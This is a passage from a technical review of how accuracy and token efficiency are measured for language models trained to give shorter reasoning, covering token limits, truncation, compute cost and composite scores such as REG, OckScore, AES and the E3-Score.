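| Minerva | 43.4%, 5,413 tokens | 48.5%, 2,494 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4%, 3,099 tokens | 87.6%, 1,868 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.1%, 7,017 tokens | 62.9%, 2,969 |
| Average | 64.4%, 5,945 tokens | 64.0%, 2,628 |

The shortened model dominates the original on three tests, but gives up accuracy for shorter outputs on the other two. The abstract nevertheless describes accuracy as consistently maintained or improved. The loss on AIME is only two questions, but on MATH-500 it is 19 out of 500. A frontier plotted from averages would hide both losses, because average accuracy falls by just 0.4 points. By contrast, the 4B model has higher accuracy and uses 16–32% fewer tokens on all five tests.

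Yang and colleagues also conclude that a shared limit is fundamentally better than an explicit length penalty. They tried the penalty at two weightings, and training collapsed both times. Other groups have trained with explicit penalties without a collapse, so the two failed runs are better evidence about this setup than about penalties in general. Their comparison across one to five problems per prompt is stronger, because they vary the number for the original model as well as their own.

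Chance also favours methods with more plotted points. A frontier keeps only the best results, so a method with ten noisy checkpoints has more chances of a lucky score than a method with one.

The choice of axes can also change how large a trade-off looks. On a plot 10 centimetres high, a three-point accuracy loss spans 3 millimetres if the axis runs from 0 to 100%, but 6 centimetres if it runs from 90 to 95%. A logarithmic token axis gives every halving the same width, so going from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 looks as valuable as going from 20,000 to 10,000, although it saves a tenth as many tokens.

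### Are tokens the right cost?

Tokens are easy to count, but the user pays in computation, money and waiting time. Prucs and colleagues compared 19 open models on five tests and replaced tokens with an estimate of the arithmetic operations per question. Part of that cost is the same for every token. The rest comes from attention, the step in which each new token looks back at all the earlier ones, so it grows with the square of the length. For a response of L tokens and a short prompt, roughly,

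cost = aL + bL²,

where a and b depend on the model. In the models they used as illustrations, attention takes about 12% of the computation at 4,000 tokens, 35% at 16,000 and over half at 32,000.

Token counts therefore understate the savings on very long responses. If attention takes half the computation at 32,000 tokens, cutting a response from 32,000 tokens to 16,000 saves about 62% of the computation, while cutting one from 4,000 to 2,000 saves about 53%. Sets of responses with the same mean length can also need different amounts of computation. One response of 32,000 tokens and one of almost none need a third more than two of 16,000.

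These corrections rarely change whether a starting model or its shortened version is more efficient, but they can change the ranking of different models. Prucs and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models led the frontier because they use only some of their parameters for each token, so they could write long responses with less compute. Some small models also reached the frontier by reasoning at length. Both kinds of model would look inefficient if accuracy were plotted against tokens. Prices differ even more. Zeng and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro's output at $12 per million tokens and estimate $0.10 for serving their own 4B model.

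The ranking of two models can reverse when efficiency is measured in waiting time instead of tokens. Liu and colleagues had their models write many responses to each AIME 2024 question in parallel and measured pass@k. With 16 responses, the original 7B model solved 83.3% in 221 seconds per question, and the shortened model solved 75.2% in 34 seconds. The shortened model needed 256 responses to reach 83.3%, which took 85 seconds per question but, at the models' average lengths, about four times as many tokens as the original. The single-response accuracy that is usually reported was almost the same for both models, at 55.4% against 55.6%.

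## Token limits at test time and unfinished answers

Accuracy and mean token counts both depend on the token limit, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may write in a response. The truncation rate is the share of responses that reach this limit without ending. Graders normally count a truncated response as wrong, even if the model was one line away from the right answer.

Suppose a model writes N responses, of which F finish within the limit and C are correct. Every correct response is also a finished one, so

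C/N = F/N × C/F,

or, in words,

accuracy = share finished × accuracy among finished responses.

The share of responses a model finishes is 1 minus its truncation rate. A model that finishes 80% of its responses and gets 75% of those right has an accuracy of 60%, as does a model that finishes 60% and gets all of those right.

Brevity training tends to raise the share of responses that finish, because shorter responses are less likely to hit the token limit. Measured accuracy can therefore rise even if the model has become worse at solving the problems.

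### A gain at 8,000 tokens and a loss at 32,000

Here are 100 responses from a hypothetical starting model and 100 from a version trained for brevity, sorted by how long each would be without a token limit.

| Full length of response | Starting model | Shortened model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 tokens | 50 responses, 45 correct | 90 responses, 60 correct |
| 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 45 responses, 27 correct | 9 responses, 4 correct |
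| Over 32,000 tokens | 5 responses | 1 response |

The same responses give opposite results at the two limits.

| Token limit | Starting model | Shortened model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 50% × 90.0% = 45% | 90% × 66.7% = 60% | +15 points |
| 32,000 | 95% × 75.8% = 72% | 99% × 64.6% = 64% | −8 points |

A limit of 8,000 tokens cuts off 27 of the starting model's otherwise correct answers but only 4 of the shortened model's. A paper that tested only at that limit could therefore truthfully report that brevity training raised accuracy by 15 points.

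The low limit also distorts the token counts, because a response cut off at 8,000 tokens counts as 8,000 however long it would have become. Suppose responses in the top and middle rows average 5,000 and 16,000 tokens for the starting model, and 3,500 and 12,000 for the shortened model. The shortened model then uses 39% fewer tokens at the 8,000-token limit and 60% fewer at 32,000. The low limit therefore understates the token saving from brevity training, while making its effect on accuracy look better than it is.

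The 15-point gain is real for a user whose software stops every response at 8,000 tokens, but it is misleading as evidence that the model with shorter responses is better at solving the problems.

Accuracy among finished responses can also mislead. The starting model's figure falls from 90.0% to 75.8% when the limit rises, even though the responses themselves are the same. Long responses tend to come from hard questions, so the responses that finish under a low limit mostly answer easy ones. At 8,000 tokens, the shortened model seems 23 points less accurate than the starting model by this measure, because the starting model is scored on only its 50 shortest responses, while the shortened model is scored on 90.

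### Finishing more often or answering better

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting both factors for every model. They tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a synthetic benchmark in which a model must track changes to several people's attributes through a long list of statements. The prompt and response shared a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table shows two pairs of models from 2025.

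| Model | Accuracy | Finished | Accuracy among finished | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 98% | 78% | 6,232 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 77% | 97% | 14,416 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 51% | 88% | 58% | 12,013 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 46% | 79% | 58% | 15,046 |

OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost equally accurate, but they fail for different reasons. o4-mini nearly always finishes, but more than a fifth of its finished answers are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro is right on 97% of the problems it finishes, but it runs out of tokens on almost a quarter of all problems. The 97% probably overstates its accuracy somewhat, because the problems it failed to finish are likely to be harder than average. Kaiser and colleagues stress that its low completion rate is specific to this token limit and is not a fixed property of the model.

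Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by giving Phi-4-reasoning further reinforcement learning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is 5 points less accurate than Phi-4-reasoning on CogniLoad, entirely because it finishes its answers less often. If a brevity method shortened its responses to the length of Phi-4-reasoning's and changed nothing else, the method would appear to raise accuracy by 5 points.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, splits the change in accuracy between a starting model and its trained version. Let s be the share finished and a the accuracy among finished responses. Then

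change in accuracy = (s_new − s_old) × a_new + s_old × (a_new − a_old).

The left product is the part due to finishing, and the right product is the part due to what Yang calls reliability, meaning being right once finished. In the invented example at 8,000 tokens, finishing contributes +26.7 points and reliability −11.7. The split is partly a matter of convention, since multiplying the change in finishing by the old accuracy instead gives +36 and −21, with the same total.

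Yang applied the split to 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared each with the reasoning model its developers had started reinforcement learning from. The tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, with eight responses per problem. Yang also counted separately the problems that only one of the two models could solve, but these never added more than 2.1 points.

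At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished 12–65% of their physics responses and 56–90% of their MATH-500 responses. Changes in whether responses finished accounted for 82% of the changes in accuracy at these limits, counting both gains and losses.

The starting models could solve many of these problems with a higher token limit. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at 4,000 tokens. On those problems, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the trained models. Selecting problems on which one group of models did well would normally exaggerate that group's lead, so Yang used four of the eight responses to select the problems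 and the other four to score them.

Some of the gains came from reliability rather than faster finishing. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics responses within the token limit used in training. In those 16 pairs, the trained models gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing.

In the other four pairs, finishing more responses contributed 7.8 points and reliability only 0.2. But this split can hide an improvement in reliability, because the problems a trained model newly finishes tend to be hard, which lowers its accuracy among finished responses. When Yang measured reliability only on problems that both models nearly always finished, the gain was 2.1 points. The same correction would help with brevity-trained models, which also finish hard problems their starting models left unfinished.

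Low limits can also make training look harmful. Three models trained to write at length, QuestA and two from the Polaris project, scored below their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the longer limits used in their training. Even at its longer limit, QuestA still scored 7 points below its starting model on MATH-500.

Yang recommends reporting the share of responses that finished beside each accuracy figure, and comparing a trained model with its starting model at or above the token limit used in training. The second rule is too weak for methods that encourage brevity. It would allow a model trained with a 4,000-token limit to be tested at 4,000 tokens, where its starting model might leave half its responses unfinished. The test limit should be high enough for the most verbose model in the comparison to finish its responses.

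### Accuracy at a range of limits

A budget–accuracy curve plots one model's accuracy against a range of token limits. Unless the prompt states the limit, researchers can generate each response once at the highest limit, cut it off at each lower one, and grade the results, so the curve need not take much more compute than a single test.

Wu and colleagues tested at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three rewards for short correct answers, sampling eight responses per question and letting each run to 16,000 tokens. One was the plain cut-off at 4,000 tokens. Another was Laser, in the form

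r = 1.4 for a correct response under 4,000 tokens, 1 for a longer correct one, and 0 for a wrong one.

The third came from Kimi-1.5, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Let d be a response's relative length, which increases linearly from 0 for the shortest response in the group to 1 for the longest. A correct response earns 1 + 0.4 × (0.5 − d), which ranges from 1.2 down to 0.8. A wrong response earns 0 if d is at most 0.5, and otherwise 0.4 × (0.5 − d), which falls to −0.2 for the longest.

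The Kimi-style reward gave the best accuracy at a limit of 2,000 tokens, but the same model's accuracy collapsed at 32,000. Laser's accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell while its responses were getting shorter, then recovered as training continued. On LiveCodeBench, the Kimi-style reward again did best at 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy did not collapse at higher limits, where it was about level with the others.

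The reward formulas may explain this. Laser gives no extra reward for shortening a response further once it is below 4,000 tokens. The Kimi-style reward compares each response with the others in its group, so being shorter always increases the reward, even when all the responses are already short.

Testing only at 2,000 tokens would therefore have favoured the reward that reduced accuracy most at 32,000. Testing only at 32,000 and stopping early would have measured Laser near its lowest score. Wu and colleagues plot these comparisons but don't list the scores, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

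They found a similar conflict when they let the cut-off adapt. On Qwen3-0.6B, they set it at the 90th percentile of the lengths of correct responses, so the longest tenth of correct responses always went unrewarded. With a 4,000-token limit at test time, accuracy was better than with a fixed cut-off, but with a 32,000-token limit it was about the same or worse.

Training for accuracy alone can appear to reduce accuracy when the token limit is low. Gao and colleagues report that their accuracy-only 7B model beats the distilled model by 7.2 points at 32,000 tokens but is less accurate than the distilled model at limits below 8,000. At those lower limits, the accuracy-only model would be a weaker baseline for evaluating a brevity-trained model.

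The ranking of starting models can also change with the token limit. Gao and colleagues trained many versions of each starting model and recorded the best accuracy that any version reached at each limit, averaged over four mathematics tests.

| Token limit | Best version of the distilled 7B model | Best version of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| 1,024 | 38.6% | 29.3% |
| 2,048 | 46.9% | 39.0% |
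| 4,096 | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| 8,192 | 59.3% | 62.4% |
| 16,384 | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| 32,768 | 65.3% | 72.9% |

The distilled 7B model is 9 points ahead with a limit of 1,024 tokens but nearly 8 points behind with a limit of 32,768, so a claim that either model is more accurate is unclear without the token limit.

### What happens to a response at the limit

The models in this table score above zero even with no reasoning because Gao and colleagues force an immediate answer when a response is truncated, rather than counting it as wrong. As in REO-RL's training, they add a sentence saying that the answer has just become clear, then open a box for the model to fill in. The model therefore gets credit if it had worked out the answer before it was cut off.

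With this rule, a new term joins the formula:

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × g,

where g is the accuracy of the forced answers. In the invented example, suppose that both models get 30% of forced answers right. At 8,000 tokens the starting model rises from 45% to 60% and the shortened model from 60% to 63%, so the apparent gain falls from 15 points to 3.

Some researchers use a looser rule that ends the model's thinking at the limit but lets it write a summary before answering. Gao and colleagues object that a model can keep reasoning inside the summary, and that training could teach it to do more of this. Two evaluations with the same 8,000-token limit can therefore allow different amounts of reasoning.

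A forced answer also measures something that ordinary users don't get. Unless their software adds the same instruction, they receive an unfinished response.

### The Reasoning Efficiency Gap

Gao and colleagues turn the whole budget–accuracy curve into one number. Let J(L) be a model's accuracy at token limit L, and J*(L) the best accuracy that any of their trained versions reached at that limit. The Reasoning Efficiency Gap, or REG, is

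REG = Σ [J*(L) − J(L)], summed over every L from 1 to Lmax.

The gap is the area between the model's curve of accuracy against token limit and the best curve, so a smaller gap is better. Gao and colleagues estimate it from 32 limits up to 16,384 tokens instead of testing every limit. Their accuracy-only 7B model has a gap of about 1,425, which divided by 16,384 gives an average accuracy shortfall of 8.7 percentage points. Their method, REO-RL, reduces the gap by 56% to about 628, an average shortfall of 3.8 points.

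The gap depends on which models form the best curve. Gao and colleagues built their curve by training with token limits from 512 to 32,000, with several length rewards, and with pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If a better method is found later, the best curve rises and every model's gap grows.

The difference between two models' gaps stays the same, because the best curve cancels out in the subtraction, but the percentage improvement changes. If new models added 500 to both gaps, the accuracy-only model's gap would be 1,925 and REO-RL's would be 1,128, so the same improvement would be a 41% reduction instead of 56%.

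Gaps for different starting models are hard to compare for the same reason. Qwen3-4B starts with a gap of 640 and the distilled 7B model with a gap of 1,470, but this difference partly reflects how much Gao and colleagues improved each model.

REG can also hide an accuracy loss, since gains at low token limits can outweigh losses at high ones. Its sum stops at 16,384 tokens, although the accuracy tests allow 32,000. Some of the results follow, with each reduction and accuracy change measured from the same model.

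| Model and training | Test | Reduction in REG | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, 4,000-token training limit | Average of four | 27.5% | 64.4% → 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000-token training limit | Average of four | 63.4% | 71.3% → 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, REO-RL | Average of four | 75.9% | 71.3% → 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, REO-RL | AIME 2025 | 68.2% | 67.2% → 59.0% |

For the distilled 7B model, "before" means the accuracy-only version. With the short training limit, the model loses over 10 points of accuracy while its REG improves by more than a quarter. Gao and colleagues print the accuracies beside the gaps and acknowledge that some loss remains, but a reader who saw only the percentage reductions in REG would miss it.

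### When a longer limit doesn't help

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, accuracy often fell at the longest response lengths. Truncation might explain this, since the main tests limited responses to 32,000 tokens. To check, the researchers retested their versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of 64,000.

The pattern remained. Truncation rates also hardly changed, so most responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. The 32,000-token limit therefore does not explain the losses, at least for this model.

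The unfinished responses still matter, because a response that never ends counts as wrong at either limit. Some may repeat themselves. Kaiser and colleagues found heavily repeated text at the end of truncated responses from several models on CogniLoad. The same distilled 1.5B model failed to finish 85.9% of its responses on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles.

Doubling the limit therefore helps show why responses are truncated. If many more responses finish and are correct, the old limit was too low. If the truncation rate barely changes, the model probably has trouble stopping, and brevity training that fixes this brings a real improvement in accuracy.

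### Whose tokens are averaged

Wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones. Among responses that finished, Kaiser and colleagues found that wrong ones used 1.23 times as many tokens on average. If p is a model's accuracy, its mean response length is

p × (mean length of correct responses) + (1 − p) × (mean length of wrong responses).

Some papers report average length for correct responses only, which leaves out many of the tokens a model generates. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time both before and after brevity training. Its correct responses shrink from an average of 4,000 tokens to 2,500, while its incorrect ones grow from 6,000 to 9,000. The average for correct responses falls by 37.5%, but the average for all responses rises by about 6%, from 4,800 tokens to 5,100.

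Wrong responses also caused most of the late growth in length under He and colleagues' linear penalty. Wu and colleagues examined another reward, which ignored every response over the target length, correct or not. After about 200 steps, the model began writing responses longer than the target, and almost all of them were wrong. The average length of correct responses would have missed nearly all of this increase.

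Averaging token counts over only the correct responses can also make a loss of accuracy look like a reduction in token use. If a model solves an easy question in 2,000 tokens and a hard one in 10,000, its average is 6,000. If it then stops solving the hard question, the average falls to 2,000, even if the model writes as much as before.

Using the same questions for every model prevents this. Gao and colleagues picked 71 questions that each of seven models got right more than half the time, then averaged the lengths of the correct responses.

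| Model | Accuracy on the 71 questions | Mean length of correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model trained with REO-RL | 93.5% | 4,524 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2% | 5,156 |
| Accuracy-only 7B model | 93.5% | 7,732 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.9% | 8,899 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with thinking | 90.0% | 17,479 |

This is good evidence that the REO-RL model uses fewer tokens when it correctly answers questions that all seven models can usually solve. It is weak evidence about hard questions, because the selection removes them, and no evidence about the length of wrong responses. Across all four tests, the REO-RL model's right and wrong responses together average 5,966 tokens.

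Researchers can also average the wrong set of responses by accident. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes an attempt to reproduce the method from *Sample More to Think Less* by sampling 16 responses per question and training on the shortest eight. Early in training, the logged average length was lower than in ordinary training, but the software had computed it after discarding the longer half of the responses. Later, even this filtered average rose above that of ordinary training, and the researchers could not reproduce the reported reduction in length.

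A model can also give short responses during training and long ones at test time. Gao and colleagues trained some Qwen3 models with only a correctness reward and a limit on response length. They started with a limit of 16,000 tokens, halved it each time training converged, and tested every version with the usual 32,000-token limit.

| Training limit | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.1%, 11,922 tokens | 71.3%, 12,309 tokens |
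| 8,000 | 64.7%, 8,100 | 65.9%, 5,924 |
| 4,000 | 57.0%, 6,584 | 61.2%, 5,382 |
| 2,000 | 50.3%, 9,728 | 54.9%, 4,180 |
| 1,000 | 41.6%, 18,316 | 40.5%, 3,481 |

Qwen3-8B's responses get shorter with each tighter training limit, although the last version still averages more than three times the length allowed in training. Qwen3-4B's responses shrink at first and then grow. After training with a 1,000-token limit, it uses 54% more tokens than the starting model and is 28 points less accurate. On AIME 2024, its mean response length rises from 14,809 to 22,992 tokens, while its accuracy falls from 72.1% to 25.9%.

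Gao and colleagues don't explain this growth. One possible cause is that a response that hit the limit in training earned nothing, no matter how much longer it would have run, so the model had no incentive to stop once it had passed 1,000 tokens. If every test response either ended at about 1,000 tokens or ran to the 32,000-token limit, an average of 18,316 would mean that just over half ran to the limit. The truncation rate would show whether this estimate is roughly right, but the results table gives only accuracy, mean length and REG. A test at the 1,000-token training limit would not have revealed the growth, because no response could have run any longer.

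## Scores that combine accuracy and length in one number

Tables of accuracy and token counts quickly become hard to read. *APR* (Chang, Zhu et al., 2026) compares 17 models on five mathematics tests, which makes 170 numbers. A Pareto frontier narrows the choice but doesn't rank the models on it, so many papers also merge accuracy and length into one score.

To use a composite score, researchers must also decide how much accuracy they would give up for a given reduction in tokens. Anyone choosing between a model with short outputs and a more accurate one with long outputs has to make the same decision. If researchers fix the formula in advance, they can't later pick the weighting that favours their own method.

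However, the rate is often hard to see in the formula. One way to find it is to calculate how much accuracy a model can lose after halving its tokens before its score falls below the starting model's.

### Accuracy per token

The simplest score divides accuracy by length. Kaiser and colleagues use correct answers per 1,000 tokens:

score = 1,000 × accuracy / mean tokens.

When the score is accuracy divided by thousands of tokens, a model with 40% accuracy at 2,000 tokens scores 0.20, and one with 80% at 6,000 tokens scores 0.13. The first model ranks higher although it gets most questions wrong. A model that halves its tokens can lose half its correct answers and keep the same score.

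The ratio measures how many correct answers a model produces from a fixed token budget, given an endless supply of equally useful questions. With a million tokens, the first model would produce 200 correct answers and the second 133. But most users have a fixed set of questions. On 100 questions, the first model gets 40 right using 200,000 tokens and the second gets 80 right using 600,000. The second model uses 10,000 more tokens for each extra correct answer, which is a small amount if a wrong answer does any harm.

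The same reversal happens with real models. On CogniLoad, GPT-5 is more accurate than o3 (92% against 89%) but has a lower combined score because it uses 6,897 tokens to o3's 5,869. On the same test, o4-mini's combined score is 2.3 times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though Gemini's finished answers are right far more often.

Averaging can distort the ratio further. If one correct response takes 100 tokens and another takes 10,000, together they yield about 0.2 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, but the average of their separate ratios is about 5. Kaiser and colleagues avoid this by dividing total correct answers by total tokens. Averaging over several tests causes a similar problem. *From Long to Short* (2025) also divides accuracy by length, and it gives Phi-4-Reasoning a score of 5.18 on a test where the model averages 1,594 tokens and 0.50 on one where it averages 13,732. The average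 of these two scores would mostly reflect the test with short responses.

### Pricing the extra tokens

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, score only what the additional tokens buy. Their Token Economy Score compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning baseline:

score = accuracy gain in percentage points / (reasoning model's tokens / baseline's tokens).

If the 40% model is the baseline, the 80% model gains 40 points with three times the tokens, so it scores 13.3. Wani and colleagues treat a score of 1 as break-even, so a model that uses five times the tokens must gain five points. They describe this as a convention that users can adjust.

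The score is most informative when it compares neighbouring settings. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to extra high increases its accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2.3 points, less than one question is worth. The higher setting scores 3.76 against the non-reasoning baseline but only 1.02, barely above break-even, against medium effort. Raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's effort from high to maximum lowers its accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 1.7 points, which gives a score of −0.62.

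To judge brevity training this way, researchers should use the shortened model as the baseline and ask whether the original's extra tokens are worthwhile. An original that uses twice as many tokens must be at least two points more accurate. The formula does not work with the original as the baseline, because when accuracy falls, a bigger saving makes the score worse. A shortened model that loses four points scores −8 if it halves its tokens and −16 if it cuts them by three quarters.

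Wani and colleagues also warn against reading the score without the baseline and final accuracies. A model that goes from 1% to 5% accuracy while using twice as many tokens scores 2, although it still gets 95% of the questions wrong.

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, subtract a penalty for length instead. With accuracy in percentage points and T as the mean token count,

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + T/10,000).

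The 40% model now scores 38.2 and the 80% model 75.3. Because of the logarithm, the value of halving the tokens depends on the starting length. Going from 40,000 tokens to 20,000 is worth 5.1 points of accuracy, going from 8,000 to 4,000 is worth 2.5, and going from 2,000 to 1,000 is worth only 0.9.

The multiplier of 10 is a judgement, and it determines which setting ranks first on OckBench's 200 questions. GPT-5.5 at medium effort ranks first with 86.0% accuracy and 4,692 tokens, just ahead of extra-high effort with 90.0% and 13,271 tokens. Extra-high effort would rank first if the multiplier were below about 8.7.

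Du and colleagues got a multiplier of about 20 when they fitted the formula to the frontier of their own results. They also listed 22 expectations about how models should rank, such as larger models above smaller ones in the same family, and multipliers of about 2 to 6 met these best. They chose 10, between the two, and don't claim that it is the right economic rate. Because they chose the multiplier partly to rank larger models higher, the score is weak evidence that larger models are more efficient.

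The penalty can also exceed the credit a model earns for correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B gets 21.5% of the questions right with 116,222 tokens and scores −3.9, while a model that answered every question wrongly in a few words would score about 0.

Like any composite score, OckScore can rise when accuracy falls. Du and colleagues blended the weights of two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason at length and one that answers more directly. The blend answered 20.0% of their mathematics questions correctly, compared with 22.0% for the long-reasoning version, but it used 56% fewer tokens, so its OckScore was higher (17.06 compared with 16.29). The paper specifies natural logarithms for the length penalty, but most scores in its table of these results match the formula only with base-10 logarithms, which make the penalty less than half as large. With natural logarithms, the blend would still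 score higher, at about 12.1 compared with 8.9, but the printed scores aren't comparable with those on the main leaderboard.

### The Accuracy–Efficiency Score

Papers on brevity training often use the Accuracy–Efficiency Score, or AES, which Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, introduced along with a method for shortening responses. Let ΔL be the fraction of tokens saved and ΔA the relative change in accuracy, both measured from the starting model. Then

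AES = ΔL + 3 × ΔA if accuracy rises or stays the same,

AES = ΔL − 5 × |ΔA| if accuracy falls.

The starting model scores 0. Luo and colleagues say they weighted losses more heavily than gains to discourage losses, but they don't justify the values of 3 and 5.

Halving the tokens adds 0.5 to AES, enough to cancel a 10% relative loss in accuracy. A model that falls from 60% to 54% while halving its tokens therefore scores 0, the same as if nothing had changed. A model that falls from 90% to 81% with the same token savings also scores 0, although its errors nearly double. No model can save more than all its tokens, so a relative loss above 20% always gives a negative score, but token savings can offset a smaller loss.

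The scores in the original paper don't always follow its formula. When Luo and colleagues prompted Marco-o1-7B to solve problems quickly, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.2% to 81.7% and its mean length from 530 tokens to 447. The formula gives −0.26, but the table lists 0.41, which results from adding three times the accuracy loss instead of subtracting five times that loss. The listed score is close to that of O1-Pruner, which scores 0.43 with 91.4% accuracy and a mean length of 343 tokens. The error raises the scores of rival methods, so it doesn't undermine O1-Pruner's lead, but it makes the prompt's poor performance hard to see.

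A high AES doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its accuracy, although Chang and colleagues describe the score as a test of whether a model's responses get shorter "without sacrificing reasoning accuracy". In their MATH-500 results, a 7B model trained with the ShorterBetter method saved 68% of its tokens and had an AES of 0.45, even though its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 82.6%. Arora and Zanette's model had a lower AES of 0.34 because it saved only 26% of its tokens, though its accuracy rose to 89.1%.

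Chang and colleagues' method, APR, penalises the text a model writes after it has settled on an answer. Some of their 7B results are below. The starting model averages 55.2% accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy | Tokens saved | AES overall | AES on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLER | 64.6% | 55.5% | 1.06 | 1.60 |
| APR | 61.6% | 56.7% | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Laser-DE | 63.2% | 43.6% | 0.87 | 1.10 |
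| ShorterBetter | 56.7% | 57.3% | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Arora and Zanette | 59.2% | 18.1% | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The APR paper reports clear advantages in AES on every test except AIME 2024, where APR ranks third among the 7B models and fourth among the 1.5B models. That exception matters because AIME has the longest responses of the five tests. The claim is also too strong for the other four. The 7B DLER model has a higher AES than APR on all five tests, and the 1.5B DLER model is ahead on four and level on MATH-500. The overall score also ranks APR above Laser-DE, a version of Laser that is more accurate than APR on every test but saves fewer tokens. That ranking is reasonable for a user who accepts the score's exchange rate between accuracy and length, but the score alone doesn't show that APR saves more tokens at lower accuracy.

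The token limit affects the scores too. Chang and colleagues stopped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the starting 7B model scored 37.7% on AIME 2024. Arora and Zanette measured 56.3% for the same model with a limit of 32,000. APR's 44.0% therefore counts as a gain over 37.7% and adds a large bonus to its AES. Measured from 56.3%, it would be a relative loss of 22%, too large for any token saving to offset. APR's model might also score higher with a longer limit, so its AES at 32,000 tokens is unknown.

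AES is just as sensitive to the choice of comparison model. Gao and colleagues' 7B model trained with REO-RL would score 0.69 against the distilled model but only 0.36 against the accuracy-only model. The accuracy-only model would score 0.22 against the distilled model, even though its responses are 16% longer.

Researchers also compute AES in different ways:

- **Averaging over tests.** Chang and colleagues average accuracy and length over the tests and then compute one score. *Lightning Weave* (2026) computes a score for each test and averages the scores, which gives more weight to tests with low starting accuracy. For Chang and colleagues' 1.5B starting model, with 19.2% on AIME 2024, one more correct AIME question would add 0.52 to the AIME score, slightly more than halving the tokens would. Switching between the two averages also reverses the order of two Laser models in their table.
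- **Counting tokens.** *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) counts only the reasoning and leaves out the final answer, so that differences in answer formatting don't affect the result. *BFS-PO* (2026) does the same on some tests but includes the answer on others. If a model goes from 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer to 2,000 and 1,500, it saves 50% by one count and 22% by the other.

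Random noise also lowers the average of separate scores, because accuracy losses weigh more than equal gains. If a model's accuracy rises by 10% on one test and falls by 10% on another, its average AES drops by 0.1.

### The E3-Score

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise AES in *EffiReason-Bench* for its hand-picked weights and its split formula, which they call discontinuous. Strictly, the formula is continuous, and only its slope changes, from 3 to 5, when accuracy starts to fall. They also object that accuracy per token undervalues small gains by models that are already accurate.

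Their alternative, the E3-Score, starts with two ratios. One compares the odds of a correct answer, A/(1 − A), after and before shortening. The other divides the old token count by the new one:

r_acc = [A/(1 − A)] / [A₀/(1 − A₀)],

r_tok = T₀/T,

where A₀ and T₀ belong to the starting model. The score combines them as

E3 = [w × r_acc^ρ + (1 − w) × r_tok^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Economists use this form to model how easily one input can replace another. A score of 1 means no change overall.

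Huang and colleagues use odds because they make gains near the top count for more. Going from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.22, while going from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.11. They set w to the starting accuracy, so that accuracy matters more when the starting model is already strong and nobody has to tune the weight. They set ρ to −1 so that a large token saving can't fully make up for lost accuracy. With these choices, the formula becomes a weighted harmonic mean:

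E3 = 1 / [A₀/r_acc + (1 − A₀)/r_tok].

The E3-Score heavily penalizes even small accuracy losses when the starting model is accurate. TokenSkip, which removes the tokens that contribute least to the answer, cuts Qwen2.5-14B's token use on GSM8K by 21% and lowers its accuracy from 93.63% to 93.10%. The loss is only seven questions out of 1,319, but the E3-Score is 0.93, below the break-even value of 1.

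For weak starting models, the score can reward a serious loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested LLaMA 1B on LogiQA, a multiple-choice logic test. Chain-of-Draft, which tells the model to keep each reasoning step very short, lowered the model's accuracy, while TokenSkip nearly doubled it.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean tokens | r_acc | r_tok | E3-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.29% | 461 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
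| Chain-of-Draft | 8.60% | 106 | 0.56 | 4.35 | 2.22 |
| TokenSkip | 27.19% | 263 | 2.24 | 1.75 | 1.81 |

For Chain-of-Draft, the calculation is

E3 = 1 / (0.143/0.564 + 0.857/4.351) = 1 / (0.253 + 0.197) = 2.22.

Because the starting accuracy is 14.29%, the score gives accuracy a weight of only 0.143 and tokens a weight of 0.857. Chain-of-Draft therefore scores higher than TokenSkip despite losing 40% of the model's correct answers. Even if TokenSkip had answered every question correctly with the same 263 tokens, it would have scored only 2.05.

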